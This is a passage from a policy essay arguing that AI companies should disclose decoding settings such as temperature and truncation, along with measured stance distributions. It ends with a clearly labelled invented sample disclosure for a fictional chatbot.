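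Companies could end the confusion over conversions like DeepSeek's by publishing the setting values that reach the model and the order in which the software applies them. It is hard to tell from a value alone how much a setting changes the answers, because the effect depends on how evenly the model's probability is spread across the possible answers to each question. But auditors still need the values to match their tests to the product.

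Companies might also fear copying. In explaining to Wan and colleagues why it withholds figures on training computation, Google argued that such numbers, combined with others, could expose trade secrets and make reverse engineering easier. Temperature does have some value of this kind. For single-token answers without truncation, anyone who knows it can undo its effect:

model's own odds = (observed odds)^T

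If users see a 69/31 split and the company publishes a temperature of 0.5, they can take the square root of the odds, about 2.25, to get 1.5, so the model's own split is 60/40. A competitor could use this to imitate the model more accurately, and an auditor could use it to separate the effects of decoding from those of training. Keeping the temperature secret can't be worth much, though, since Google already publishes default settings for developers, and OpenAI's error messages reveal GPT-5's temperature. The settings that remain hidden are mostly those of consumer products.

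Publishing stance distributions would show readers what they want to know, which is how often a model takes each position. To measure the distributions for 200 questions to within 5 percentage points, a company would need up to 77,000 answers for one language and one version of the product. Generating them would take a trivial amount of computing for a large laboratory, but someone would also have to choose the questions and check the classifier that labels the answers.

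The more serious worry is that disclosure would give governments figures to complain about, such as a table showing that a chatbot opposes a government's policy in 62 per cent of its answers. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) likened the US order to China's state-driven approach and reported that it encourages companies to censor their chatbots. Government Executive (2025) reported similar concern among experts about excluding models whose output the administration dislikes. Changing the temperature would be a convenient way to comply, because it needs no retraining and doesn't appear in the system prompt.

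Secrecy is weak protection against such pressure, however. A US agency can already ask a vendor for its bias results in private, and the public would not know if the vendor then changed its settings. If companies published their distributions, journalists could see them change. A safer law would require companies to report these distributions but would not set a target for them. The US order does set a standard, neutrality, but does not define how to measure it.

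**Announcing changes** has a precedent in the logs Anthropic keeps for its prompts, and the transparency index already covers whether a company has a change log for its model. The difficulty is deciding which changes deserve a notice. Suppose a company measures 200 evenly split questions, with 385 answers each, before and after an update. Chance alone would shift about 10 of them by more than 7 points. With a threshold of 10 points, only about one would exceed it by chance, and a repeat test would usually show that the shift was noise. Notices should also cover retraining, because new weights can shift a model's stances more than any temperature change.

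**Giving researchers access** is the only one of the five proposals that could show why a closed product gives a particular mix. Researchers would need to vary the settings and read the token probabilities, which a competitor would also want for training a copy. To limit that risk, a laboratory could open its sampler only to approved organisations, as Anthropic does with its watermark detector, which is available to groups such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. The laboratory would then decide who may audit it, unless a regulator drew up the list.

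The index also covers whether companies disclose their policy on suing researchers who act in good faith. Anthropic promises not to sue people who report security flaws properly, but according to Stanford CRFM, the promise excludes "model testing and content issues", so it would not cover an audit of a model's stances.

Letting users choose decoding settings accommodates the different things people want from an answer. It would also fit the US order, which permits ideological judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". But a temperature slider is a poor tool for finding the other side of an argument. Even the highest setting rarely brings out a stance that the model almost never takes, and it may make the text incoherent. A button that draws several answers at T = 1 and shows how they differ would be more useful. With either control, the company would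 still decide what most people read, because most would never use it.

### A sample entry

The useful disclosure that takes the least effort combines the settings with a measurement of their effect. The company, model and all figures below are invented.

| Item | Larkspur Chat, English text answers |
|---|---|
| Model version | Larkspur 2, October 2026 |
| Temperature | 0.6 in the model, for all users |
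| Truncation | Top-p 0.95, applied after temperature |
| Conversion | The API multiplies any requested temperature by 0.6 |
| Reasoning effort | Medium, fixed |
| System prompt | Published in full |
| Watermark | On: a secret key replaces the random draw |
| Reason for the settings | Fewest loops and errors in long answers; no test of stances before the choice |
| Target for the mix of stances | None |
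| Last change | 14 October 2026: temperature lowered from 0.8 |
| Test | 30 wordings, 20 new conversations for each, at each setting |
| Labelling | A classifier that agrees with human labels on 96 per cent of answers |

| Stance on compulsory voting | In the product | At T = 1 without truncation |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 44% | 38% |
| Against | 15% | 22% |
| Presents both sides | 39% | 35% |
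| Declines to answer | 2% | 5% |

Margin of error: up to about 5 percentage points, including the effect of wording.

The last column shows that the settings remove about a third of the answers against compulsory voting, which no reader could calculate from the temperature of 0.6 alone. The row for a target follows Che and colleagues' recommendation on disclosure. Larkspur's makers have no target, so they would have to defend the 15 per cent as a side effect of a choice about text quality.

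A real entry would need many more questions, and someone other than the company should choose them. Otherwise, the company could publish only questions on which its model has collapsed, where the two columns would be identical.
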